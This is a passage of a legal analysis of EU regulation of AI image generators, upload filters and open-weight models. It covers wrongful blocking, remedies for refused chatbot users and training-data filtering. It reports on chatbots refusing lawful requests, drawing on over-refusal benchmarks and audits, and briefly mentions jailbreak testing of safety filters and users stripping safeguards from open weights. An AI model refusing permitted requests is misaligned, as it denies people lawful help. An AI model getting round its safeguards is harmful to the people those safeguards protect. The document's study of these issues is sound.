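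The remaining disagreement is about whom a service may search. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a table of the negotiating positions, the Commission, the Parliament and the Council all want "targeted" measures but mean different things by the word. The Parliament wants to limit searches to individual users and known material, with a judge's approval. The Commission and the Council want to make permanent the temporary rule that lets companies scan private messages voluntarily. The EU revived that rule in July 2026 after it had lapsed, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

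A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter wrote that success was far from certain (*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The German Bar Association warned that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. It also objected that companies' voluntary participation does not make indiscriminate surveillance lawful. The objection is fair about the effect on users, but a company's free choice is not a restriction by a public authority unless the law effectively leaves it no other option.

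Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Parliament, worked on both files. She told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and would fail in court. About the AI Act's ban, she told Soares that most AI providers already had measures against such images. The two positions are compatible because a messaging service that scans messages inspects conversations between other people, while a chatbot has to process a prompt to answer it. An automatic check therefore gives the chatbot's provider little new access.

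What happens after the check matters more. A filter that refuses a request and keeps no record intrudes much less than one that stores suspicious prompts, shows them to employees or reports users to the police. Detection orders belong to the second kind because their purpose is to find offenders. The AI Act's ban does not require reporting to the police. But a provider that kept every conversation because Recital 12 mentions following and reporting misuse would move much closer to the practice the Parliament is resisting.

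Filtering still raises privacy problems. In the Scarlet case, the Court treated automatic analysis of all traffic as active observation, and prompts often contain sensitive data. A law requiring providers to read every prompt would therefore need its own justification, and checking the finished picture would often be less intrusive. The ban is easier to defend because it does not require anyone to check prompts.

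The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) sets an outer limit. Russian law required messaging services such as Telegram, which Anton Podchasov used, to store users' communications, give the authorities access to them and help decrypt them. The court found that this breached the right to private life. According to the blog EU Law Analysis (2024), the court reasoned that weakening encryption would make routine, general and indiscriminate surveillance technically possible, and that criminals could exploit the same weakness. EFF emphasises the court's broader finding that generalised access by the authorities without sufficient safeguards impairs the very essence of the right.

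The ruling's finding on encryption has little bearing on most chatbots today. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that most emails, and Telegram chats not marked as secret, are encrypted only on their way to and from the company. The same is true of ordinary prompts, because the provider's computers have to read them. The finding would matter more if a filtering duty forced a provider to stop processing prompts in a form it could not read. The finding on access applies more widely. A law that made providers store all prompts and open them to the authorities would face the same objection as the Russian law, whether or not it mentioned encryption.

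### How a court might decide

The best case for the AI Act's ban starts with the grave, often permanent harm it targets and the narrow range of material it prohibits. Providers can choose their own safeguards, a freedom the Court treated as a protection for business in both the UPC Telekabel and Polish cases. Gregorová expected the extra cost to be minimal. Soares reported in June 2026 that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women, so voluntary measures had not been enough. The Court also interprets EU laws so that they remain valid where possible (paragraph 70).

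The Court accepted "best efforts", which weakens the objection that "reasonable and adequate" is too vague. The objection still has some force because the fines are large and the ban took effect before the Commission's guidelines were final. But providers of image generators know what they have to prevent.

The missing protection for users is a much more serious objection. The Court gave six reasons why Article 17 did not restrict expression disproportionately, and five of them have no counterpart in the ban. The ban does not forbid the blocking of lawful content, give users enforceable exceptions, make the duty to block depend on receiving information about specific content, exclude general monitoring or provide a complaints procedure. The sixth reason, guidance from the Commission, partly applies. A provider risks a heavy fine if it blocks too little, but the ban imposes no penalty for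 blocking too much.

A court could answer that the Court of Justice found those safeguards necessary because uploads containing someone's song or film are so often lawful. Realistic nude pictures of identifiable people are rarely lawful when a stranger requests them without proof of consent. A duty that puts fewer lawful requests at risk of being blocked needs to protect them less. On that view, the ban on child sexual abuse material would very probably survive, and the ban on non-consensual images probably would too. This reasoning does not support a general duty to block defamatory or harmful outputs, because the large majority of requests at risk would be lawful.

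The ban on non-consensual images would be most likely to pass the Article 17 test if courts read "reasonable" as a limit on overblocking as well as on cost, so that a filter that refuses many lawful pictures would not count as a reasonable safeguard. The text permits this reading, and Recital 14 supports it by describing the bans as "closely tailored". The ban would be harder to defend if the Commission's final guidelines judged safeguards only by how much prohibited material they let through.

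## What protects lawful users from wrongful blocking?

The AI Act's ban on sexual images does not protect users whose lawful requests a provider refuses. Platforms, by contrast, have had to protect uploaders, first under Article 17 of the Copyright Directive and now also under the Digital Services Act. The Court requires filters that let lawful uploads through and a remedy for uploads blocked by mistake. Germany has gone furthest in defining what the filters must let through.

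### Germany's presumption of lawful use

Germany implemented Article 17 in a separate statute, in force since 1 August 2021, which presumes certain uses to be lawful. A platform must publish an upload covered by this presumption even if its filter finds a match with a protected work, and the upload normally stays online during a dispute.

Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, set out the conditions. An upload must:

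- contain less than half of the protected work, or a whole image;
- combine that material with other content;
- be a minor use, or carry the user's flag that the law permits it.

A use is minor if it has no commercial purpose or earns only insignificant income, and if it involves no more than 15 seconds of film, 15 seconds of audio, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic.

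If a critic plays ten seconds of a song in a video review that earns next to nothing, the review goes online automatically. If the critic makes a living from such videos, or plays 40 seconds, the use is no longer minor, and the platform has to tell the critic about the match during the upload and let the critic flag the review as lawful. A fan who posts the complete song over a photograph of the band gets neither automatic publication nor the chance to flag the upload, because it contains more than half of the work.

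The platform must report the minor or flagged use to the rightholder, who can object through a complaints procedure that ends within a week. A rightholder whom the platform regards as trustworthy can also require the platform to block the upload until the procedure ends, if a person at the rightholder's company has reviewed the upload and declares that it substantially harms the work's commercial value. Commentators call this the red button. Films get extra protection until their first public showing is over.

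The German limits on minor uses are crude. Fifteen seconds can include the only goal of a football match, and a fair quotation from a long speech may need a minute. But the legislature sets them rather than the platform, and they settle in advance which side bears the risk of error during a dispute. That is roughly what Reda and Keller asked of member states after the Polish judgment. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementation of Art. 17 DSM Directive into German National Law* reported serious doubts about treating a minor use as lawful for the time it was online, even if the complaint shows that it infringed copyright. The Court's judgment, two months later, ruled out blocking everything first and restoring it afterwards, but it did not examine the German limits.

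Platforms were slow to apply the law. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from the German-language sites of eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, in four rounds between July and November 2021, and checked them against six duties under the Act. By the last round, no service fully complied with all six, and none clearly offered the option to flag an upload before publication. The study covered only what the services told the public and did not include test uploads. Poland's challenge was also still pending, which gave companies a reason to wait.

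The study's explanation probably still holds beyond those circumstances. A platform can owe rightholders damages for blocking too little, but for blocking too much it risks at most an injunction sought by a users' association, and only if it does so repeatedly. During the study, several platforms extended their filtering tools, but their terms did not reflect the law's protections for users.

### Where disputed uploads stayed down

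Most other member states let platforms decide how their filters work. When COMMUNIA compared 26 national laws in May 2024, it found specific rules against wrongful blocking at upload in only five, while eighteen followed the directive's wording without adding such rules. Austria's rules resemble Germany's. Czech law permits automatic blocking only of content identical or equivalent to the protected work, and Swedish law only where infringement is highly probable. Bulgarian law forbids platforms to block content that does not infringe.

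Italy, Spain and Lithuania did the opposite of Germany and required disputed uploads to stay offline while the complaint was being decided. All three passed their laws before the Court rejected that approach in April 2022, and none had changed them two years later.

COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) again describes a "minimalist approach" across the EU, with most states merely repeating the directive's rule that platforms must not block lawful uploads. Copying the directive may be the safest choice for a legislature, as Rosati argued, but it leaves the courts to work out the details, and few disputes over blocked videos reach court.

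Some states corrected the imbalance that Brieske and Peukert found in Germany. In Sweden, users can claim damages if a platform intentionally or negligently fails to protect their rights. Austria can fine platforms that block lawful uploads systematically and to a considerable extent. Czech law lets a consumer organisation seek a ban on the whole service, which COMMUNIA considers counterproductive because all users would lose access.

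### What 12.8 million disputes reveal

The best numbers on automated enforcement come from Content ID, the system YouTube uses to compare uploads with reference files from selected rightholders. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, it handled 2,502,941,368 claims that year, 14% more than in 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who appealed after a rightholder rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightholder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

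In over 90% of claims, the rightholder leaves the video online instead of blocking it and takes the advertising revenue. The figures are therefore better evidence of wrongful claims than of wrongful blocks.

Uploaders successfully disputed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. That percentage is not Content ID's error rate. Google explained in its *Transparency Report* for late 2023 that uploaders won because the claimant withdrew the claim or did not answer in time, so the figure may include some correct claims that were not worth defending. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody contested, and there are good reasons to think there are many of these.

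One reason is that many uploaders have little at stake. Someone whose holiday video would never have earned advertising revenue has no motive to dispute a claim to that revenue. When rightholders used YouTube's ordinary web form to have videos removed altogether, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals. But the form also attracts more abuse. YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests to be probable false claims of ownership, so the stakes explain only part of the difference.

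Fear is another reason that a low dispute rate can coexist with a large effect on lawful expression. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or adjusted their work before posting. They expected punishment and felt unable to use the appeals process. A quotation that a creator cuts before uploading never appears in dispute statistics. The interviews cannot show how common this is among all users.

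Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested Content ID without relying on complaints, by privately uploading several thousand videos whose copyright status they knew. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. These rates describe the test videos, so they do not mean that 45% of all claims are wrong. The researchers attribute the wrongful flags largely to copyright trolls, people who claim rights they do not have, and the system's imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use it. Better matching software would not prevent the wrongful flags caused by trolls, because the software can match the music correctly and still act on a false claim of ownership.

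This evidence supports Quintais's view that the low dispute rate suggests users rarely complain, rather than Rosati's view that it suggests the filter works.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

Even with perfect ownership data, a filter would still have to account for the exceptions for quotation, parody and pastiche. The same ten seconds of a song can be a lawful quotation in a review and an infringement as background music in an advertisement. Whether the use is lawful depends on how it relates to the rest of the video.

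The Court clarified one of these exceptions, pastiche, on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II* (C-590/23). The producers of the song "Nur mir" had copied about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" and looped it. The dispute had already lasted 20 years when Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court what counts as pastiche.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026), pastiche covers creations that evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it and engage with it in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. The dialogue can be a stylistic imitation, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Unlike parody, pastiche need not be humorous. The Court refused to treat every creative reuse as pastiche. It left the German court to apply the definition to "Nur mir".

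The Court also held that the test is objective. A person who knows the original must be able to recognise the pastiche, whatever the artist intended. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that the exception still does not cover concealed imitation and plagiarism.

Because the test is objective, a filter does not have to guess what the uploader was thinking. A fingerprint can find the two seconds of rhythm, but the same two seconds could occur in an open tribute or a concealed copy. To tell them apart, the filter would still have to judge whether a knowledgeable listener hears a dialogue between the songs. A recent language model might judge this reasonably well, but it remains an open question whether a machine's judgment counts as an independent assessment.

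Chatbots seemed to have an advantage over upload filters because a user who wants a parody or tribute usually asks for one. The request helps a filter interpret the output, but under *Pelham II* it cannot make the output lawful. If a user asks for a tribute to "Metall auf Metall" and the model returns a plain copy of the rhythm, the request does not protect the copy, because nobody who knows the original would recognise a dialogue in the copy.

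### What a refused chatbot user can demand

When a platform blocks a lawful video, the uploader has several remedies. They come from Article 17(9) of the Copyright Directive for copyright disputes, and mainly from the Digital Services Act for other kinds of content. When a stand-alone chatbot refuses a lawful request, the user has almost none of these remedies.

| | Uploader whose post a platform blocks | User whose request a chatbot refuses |
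|---|---|---|
| Reason for the block | Yes | No general duty; probably yes if the provider suspends the account over stored content |
| Complaint to the company | Yes, free of charge | No right to one |
| Human review | Yes | No |
| Outside dispute body | Yes, though under the Digital Services Act its decision is not binding | No |
| Court | Yes | Yes, but mainly under contract and consumer law |

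The right-hand column is based on the wording of the Digital Services Act, not on a court judgment. Article 17 of the Act (unrelated to Article 17 of the Copyright Directive) requires hosts to give reasons when they restrict a user because the user's information is illegal or breaches the host's terms. The listed restrictions include removing or hiding the information, suspending the service "in whole or in part" and closing the account. A user could argue that a refused prompt is information the user provided and that the refusal suspends part of the service. This argument is probably too broad, because the prompt usually stays visible in the user's history and a service that refuses one request but answers the next is hard to describe as suspended.

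Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act, on complaints and outside dispute bodies, apply only to online platforms, which make users' content available to the public, so a private chat does not qualify. Small and micro companies are generally exempt. Both articles apply if X removes a generated picture that a user posted there, but probably not if Grok refuses to make the picture.

Article 14 is more promising because it covers every intermediary service, including search engines, the category in which ChatGPT is designated. Companies must explain in their terms how they restrict information that users provide and whether they use algorithms to do so. When they enforce those restrictions, they must pay due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Refusing to search the web for something a user typed in is arguably such a restriction. The duty is harder to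 extend to answers that the model composes without searching, for the same reason that the monitoring ban probably does not cover them.

The AI Act does not protect lawful users from wrongful blocking. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to an authority that a company has breached the Act, but a provider does not breach it by blocking too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, for example in recruitment or lending, but this does not cover a chatbot's refusal to draw a picture. If a filter against nude pictures blocks an anatomy drawing, the user therefore has no authority to turn to, although a person depicted in a generated nude picture does.

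### What the terms promise

A user whose request is refused is left with the contract, but the services promise very little. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) analysed the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as of 6 November 2025. Two readers answered 59 questions about each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped settle their disagreements.

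None of the six services clearly described its features or assured users, even paying ones, of its quality, accuracy or availability. All reserved the right to change the service without notice. A user who complains of a wrongful refusal therefore cannot point to a clause the provider has broken.

All the terms also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, at the risk of losing their accounts, although users do not control the model. Someone who might lose years of saved work over one misunderstood answer has a reason to avoid lawful questions about drugs or sex, so the terms could affect chatbot users in the same way that copyright claims affected the creators in the interviews. This is plausible, but the study of terms did not test it.

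An earlier study of 13 providers, summarised by Pandit and colleagues, found that companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like platforms. If so, they want to be treated as platforms when an output is unlawful, while their users lack the remedies that platforms must offer. The Munich court's ruling on song lyrics suggests that providers may not get this treatment in copyright cases, since the court held OpenAI responsible for answers to simple prompts.

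EU consumer law can override terms that give users weak protection. Under the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. Pandit and colleagues consider the terms they studied potentially unfair under this test. The 2019 directive on digital content requires a service to be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for and to have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect. It also covers many services for which people provide personal data instead of paying money. If a service falls short, the customer can demand a repair, then a lower price or the end of the contract.

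These rules help more with a persistent fault than with a single refusal. A medical student who pays for an image generator that rejects every anatomical drawing can reasonably argue that the service does not conform. One refused birthday card does not support that argument, because every comparable service sometimes refuses harmless requests.

National courts can also apply fundamental rights when judging private contracts. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could not rely on terms that let it delete posts and block accounts, because those terms did not commit it to inform users and reconsider after hearing their replies. The case concerned posts published to other people. A German court might apply the same reasoning to a chatbot provider that closes an account, but it is unlikely to require a hearing for each refused prompt.

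### How often do chatbots refuse lawful requests?

No law requires AI providers to publish their rates of wrongful refusal, so the evidence comes from voluntary disclosures and outside tests. Anthropic has published figures for filters it built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical and similar weapons. The filters are separate models that check both prompts and answers. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that on 10,000 test prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. For a later version, published in January 2026, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

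These rates are low because the filters target a narrow subject and few people ask about nerve agents. As averages, they do not show how the filters treat lawful users whose questions come closest to what is blocked, such as toxicologists or chemistry teachers.

OR-Bench, a test that Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, measures how often language models refuse requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. A language model created 80,000 such requests by rewriting harmful ones, and other models checked the results. Among the 32 language models tested, those that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The prompts are artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users meet wrongful refusals. The results do support the concern that one-sided fines would lead to overblocking.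 Anthropic's second version shows that better engineering can reduce the trade-off for a narrow target.

The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined refusals that come from companies' own rules. Its early 2024 audit compared the hate speech and misinformation policies of six chatbots with international human rights standards and found the policies too vague and too broad. It also gave chatbots 140 prompts on contested subjects, and they refused over 40%. All refused to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports, while most wrote one supporting it. Both posts would generally be lawful in the EU. Those chatbots have since been replaced, so the percentage is out of date, but the difference in how they treated the two requests still matters because an average refusal rate would hide it.

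### Does a refused user lose anything?

Someone could object that a refused user has lost nothing, because nobody is obliged to generate a picture for them. Blocking an uploaded video deprives the person who made it of an audience and perhaps income, whereas a refused chatbot user still has the idea they started with. A print shop can also turn down an order for a poster, and the Charter protects its freedom to do so.

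The objection is largely right when a provider blocks outputs under its own policy. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), where a private shopping centre had stopped campaigners from collecting signatures on its premises. The court held that freedom of expression did not give them a right of entry, since they could reach people elsewhere. It left open whether a state must step in if a private owner's refusal makes effective expression impossible. Chatbot refusals are far from having that effect while several companies compete and users can still write, draw or search without chatbots. The situation would be different if a few providers became the only practical way to find information and all of them refused the same lawful subjects.

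Users can object when legislation blocks an output that a provider was willing to supply, even though they have no right to demand that output from the provider. This is because the Charter's freedom to receive information does not depend on anyone's duty to provide it. Similarly, a bookshop does not have to sell any particular novel, but a law forbidding every shop to sell it would still restrict readers.

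In practice, users cannot tell whether a refusal is required by law or is the company's choice. A message such as "I can't help with that" may reflect the company's own preferences, its fear of a fine or a specific legal prohibition. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies directly to refusals required by a legal prohibition and may apply to those made for fear of a fine, but a user who gets no reason does not know whether there is anything to challenge. Requiring providers to state whether a refusal rests on the law or on company policy would therefore help lawful users more than its modest cost suggests. It would also show regulators how much blocking their rules cause.

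The user then needs someone to decide the challenge. In UPC Telekabel, the Court required national procedural rules to let internet users contest a website block before a court. By the same reasoning, a law that makes AI providers block outputs should let refused users go to court. This is an inference, and a court could distinguish a website block, which affects everyone who wants to visit the site, from a single refused request. Without such a provision, the user could sue the provider under the contract. If the provider argued that the AI Act required the refusal, the national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the Act was valid, though few people would go to that trouble over one refused image.

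Applying the platforms' full system to millions of private requests would be excessive, since users can rephrase many of them. A lighter system could give users a short reason for a refusal and a button to request a second check, with a human reviewer for users who are repeatedly refused or lose an account. Staff would then see only the prompts that users chose to submit, which limits the intrusion on privacy. Because the Content ID figures show that complaints alone reveal little about wrongful blocking, the provider would also have to test its filter on lawful requests from the groups it is most likely to refuse, and publish the results.

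## Can the duty apply to open-weight models?

A provider can explain a refusal, recheck it or look for patterns of misuse only if users' requests reach its computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most requests go instead to laptops, university servers or other companies' websites.

A duty to filter fits a hosted image service because one filter covers every user. If people find a new way to get a nude picture of the singer, the provider can block it for everyone the same day by adjusting the filter. A developer that has published its weights learns of the new method only if somebody reports it. It can then release a corrected version, but users can keep the old one, and they can also remove the safeguards built into the weights. A licence can forbid removing them, but to enforce it the developer would first have to identify the users who did so.

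Copies also remain available after attempts to withdraw them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that recreate real people's likenesses, under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing AI models.

A law therefore cannot sensibly require a developer to check outputs it never sees. The law can regulate what the developer does before release, what other people build with the weights, and what the sites that distribute them do.

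### When are weights an "AI system"?

The AI Act's ban on sexual images applies to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Under Recital 97, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems, and a file of weights cannot generate outputs until a program loads it.

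On that reading, the ban does not cover a developer that publishes only weights, and a company that uses those weights to run an image website is the provider of the system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary published on a Swedish digital-rights site, also doubts that the ban covers the distribution of weights as such.

This gap is probably smaller than it looks, because developers seldom publish an image model's weights without the code to run them. Weights plus a program that turns a sentence into a picture fit the Act's definition of a system. The recital mentions an interface only as an example of the components that turn a model into a system. A court that took the ban's purpose seriously would be unlikely to let a developer avoid it by offering the code as a separate download. No court or authority has yet decided this question.

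### What the open-source exemptions cover

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). Since the new ban is part of Article 5, an open licence does not exempt a system from it.

The rule is somewhat circular for general image generators. Such a system falls under Article 5 only if it lacks adequate safeguards. If its safeguards are adequate, the exemption applies and most of the Act does not. An open-source developer therefore has to work out what "adequate" means to know whether its system is exempt.

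Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whether or not anyone has built a system around them. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations. This threshold is meant to match models that can generate text, images or video.

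Article 53(2) exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission also requires that they do not monetise the model. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

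The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce the risks even if they release the weights openly. Signatories to the code of practice promise safeguards that, given how they release the model, can withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training. This promise is harder to keep for an open release, because no control outside the weights can make up for a weak safeguard inside them.

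The code lets developers of open models warn users against copyright infringement instead of prohibiting it. It also exempts a model from the commitment to guard against theft if a more capable model is already available for download, so one company's open release can reduce another company's duties.

### Three releases under the 2026 ban

For general systems, the EU's 2026 regulation makes the provider responsible only for prohibited images that users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification". It does not define that phrase. The AI Act defines a similar term, "substantial modification", as a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, but this definition mainly matters for high-risk systems.

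The word "significant" could describe the effort a modification takes or its effect on the system. The difference matters little for the first release below but a great deal for the second.

A developer publishes the weights of a general image model that has no filter, along with the code to run them. A user types the singer's name, asks for a nude picture, and gets a realistic one. The user has modified nothing, so if the release counts as a system, the developer is its provider and probably breaches the ban. To comply, the developer would have needed safeguards built into the weights, for example by excluding nude pictures from the training data or by training the model effectively to refuse. If the developer published the weights alone, the duty falls on whoever builds a product with them.

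A developer may ship a model with a filter, a program that checks each picture before the user sees it. The package as delivered blocks the nude picture, but a user can run the model without the filter. If "significant" refers to effort, leaving out the filter is a minor change, and the developer is still responsible for what the model then produces. If it refers to effect, the user has removed the main safeguard, and the developer is not responsible.

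The effort reading fits the text better. Under Recital 12, providers should anticipate circumvention that falls short of a significant technical modification, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking about what users can easily do. Under the effect reading, a developer could comply by adding a check it expected most users to remove.

But under the effort reading, whether a developer complies depends on other people's work. A change that takes an expert a week today may take a beginner a minute once someone publishes a tool for it, so a release that complied in December 2026 might not comply a year later. A company that removes the filter and offers the result as its own service becomes the provider of that service, regardless of the original developer's legal position.

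**A model that a third party has trained for nudity.** If someone trains the general model further to undress people and publishes the result, undressing people becomes the system's intended purpose, so the release could be lawful only if the people shown had consented. Under Recital 12, the provider of such a system is expected to distribute it in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. Someone who publishes a file for anyone to download has no practical way to do that. Alexandersson regards this person as the provider of a prohibited system and considers it unlawful to share the weights on platforms available in the EU.

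That is the natural reading of the ban's purpose, but there are two difficulties. First, the person may publish only a small add-on file, which is even less of a complete system than the original weights. Second, under the AI Act, a system is supplied on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free. A business that gives away an add-on to attract customers meets that condition, but a hobbyist may not. The hobbyist may still commit a crime under national law.

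The rules on general-purpose models do not fill this gap. CADE reports that the Commission may treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, that is more than 3.3 × 10^23. Teaching an image model a new subject normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

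The original developer should not be responsible for the third party's version. Further training is the clearest example of a significant technical modification. Loading an add-on that someone else has made is a less clear case, because the user does little work. But the test in Article 5(1a) is whether the system's own design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the images foreseeable, and here the crucial ability to produce them comes from the add-on. The developer remains responsible for what its own release can do.

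### Models published before the ban

Developers published many image models years before 2 December 2026. The ban covers "placing on the market", which the AI Act defines as the first time someone makes a system available in the EU, so these developers could argue that they did this before that date.

Recital 39 of the 2026 regulation makes that argument harder. It concerns the grace period for high-risk systems and treats each unit of a system as placed on the market separately. If the same is true of downloads, a developer that still offers an old model has to meet the new standard for each new copy. The regulation has an exception for high-risk systems of an existing type, but none for prohibited systems. Applying the recital to downloads is an inference, and a court might find the idea of a "unit" too artificial for a file that anyone can copy.

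For copies that people already have, the developer's only remaining duty would be to respond to misuse. Recital 12 requires corrective measures that are reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". For an open model, that could mean replacing the download with a safer version, warning users and asking hosting sites to remove versions made for abuse, but hardly disabling copies on other people's computers.

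The draft guidelines on the ban cannot settle these questions, because the European Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court.

### Is the model itself a copy?

An output filter cannot solve the copyright problem that arises when open weights themselves contain copies of protected works. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court held that the model contained copies of the nine lyrics at issue. Although the parameters store only numerical values, the court considered it enough that the lyrics were fixed in them and that simple prompts could reproduce them. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies, since memorising a whole lyric goes beyond analysing it.

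On this reasoning, a hosted provider infringes copyright by keeping such a model on its servers. A developer that publishes the weights is in a worse position, because it offers the lyrics to the public and each download creates another copy. This is true even if no user ever asks for the lyrics. The developer would need a licence or a model that had not memorised the lyrics, and it could not recall copies already downloaded.

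On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It still argued that Stability had imported and distributed an "infringing copy", namely the model.

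The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy does not have to be a physical object. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In her view, copying the photographs to train the model did not make it one. In December 2025, she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA had shown that the model could repeat particular lyrics almost word for word. Getty relied mainly on copying during training, not on photographs still present in the weights. Both courts may therefore be right if a model is a copy of the works it has memorised and of no others. Whether a particular model is a copy would then depend on what it has memorised, which a developer can test before release. A British judgment does not bind courts in the EU, and the Munich judgment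 comes from a first-instance court.

Szpunar's (2026) opinion in the Gemini case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, may influence the Court's eventual answer. He considers "the trained model in itself" under a heading which states that using works to train language models involves acts of reproduction. But if the Court follows his advice not to answer the training questions, it will not decide whether a model is a copy.

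He also considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union. Getty's claim about training failed on territorial grounds, and the same problem will arise in the EU because companies train many models elsewhere. If the model is a copy, the place of training matters much less, because offering the weights for download in the EU could infringe copyright there.

### What a developer can do before release

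Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, so a proportionate duty would mostly concern work done before release. The most promising measure is filtering the training data, because a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one that learned it and was then trained to refuse.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed from the training data texts that could help someone create a biological threat, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Afterwards, they tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models resisted these attempts more than ten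 times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes the model's knowledge but leaves its ability to reason about what the user provides.

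The study did not test image models, and its results may not carry over to sexual images. Dangerous biology requires detailed knowledge that is hard to find, while pictures of naked adults are plentiful, so anyone who wants to train a model to draw them has the material. Filtering should still stop a person who downloads a model and simply types a request, which is the situation the ban describes when it refers to images that need no significant technical modification.

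Filtering training data can also harm lawful users. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company relaxed it in the next version a few weeks later. An ability lost through filtering is missing for every user, and a complaint cannot restore it for one medical illustrator. However, open weights give some lawful users a remedy against overblocking that the law does not provide. A hospital or a publisher of anatomy books can train an open model further on its own lawful pictures, which the customer of a hosted service usually cannot do.

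Testing is the other measure that fits an open release. The developer should test the model as people will use it, without any separate filter and after modest changes. A company that tests the model only together with its filters learns little about what it is about to publish. Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material is legally risky because the tester may create some. Recital 13 of the 2026 regulation allows such tests only where national law provides a defence, so an open-source developer in a country without one may be unable to show directly that its safeguards work.

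Documentation does less to prevent abuse, since a warning does not stop anyone who wants the picture. It helps companies that build products on the weights, because they need to know what the model can produce before they design a filter. Article 53(2) exempts open developers from preparing this information for them. The exemption makes sense as relief from paperwork, but a duty to publish safety test results would add little work and help others comply with the ban.

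### The sites that host models

The website Hugging Face offers both published weights and hosted services. It stored more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit that audits online platforms. It also offered 1.5 million "Spaces", free demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a browser. A Space receives the user's request and produces the picture on a remote computer, so it can apply an output filter like any other hosted service.

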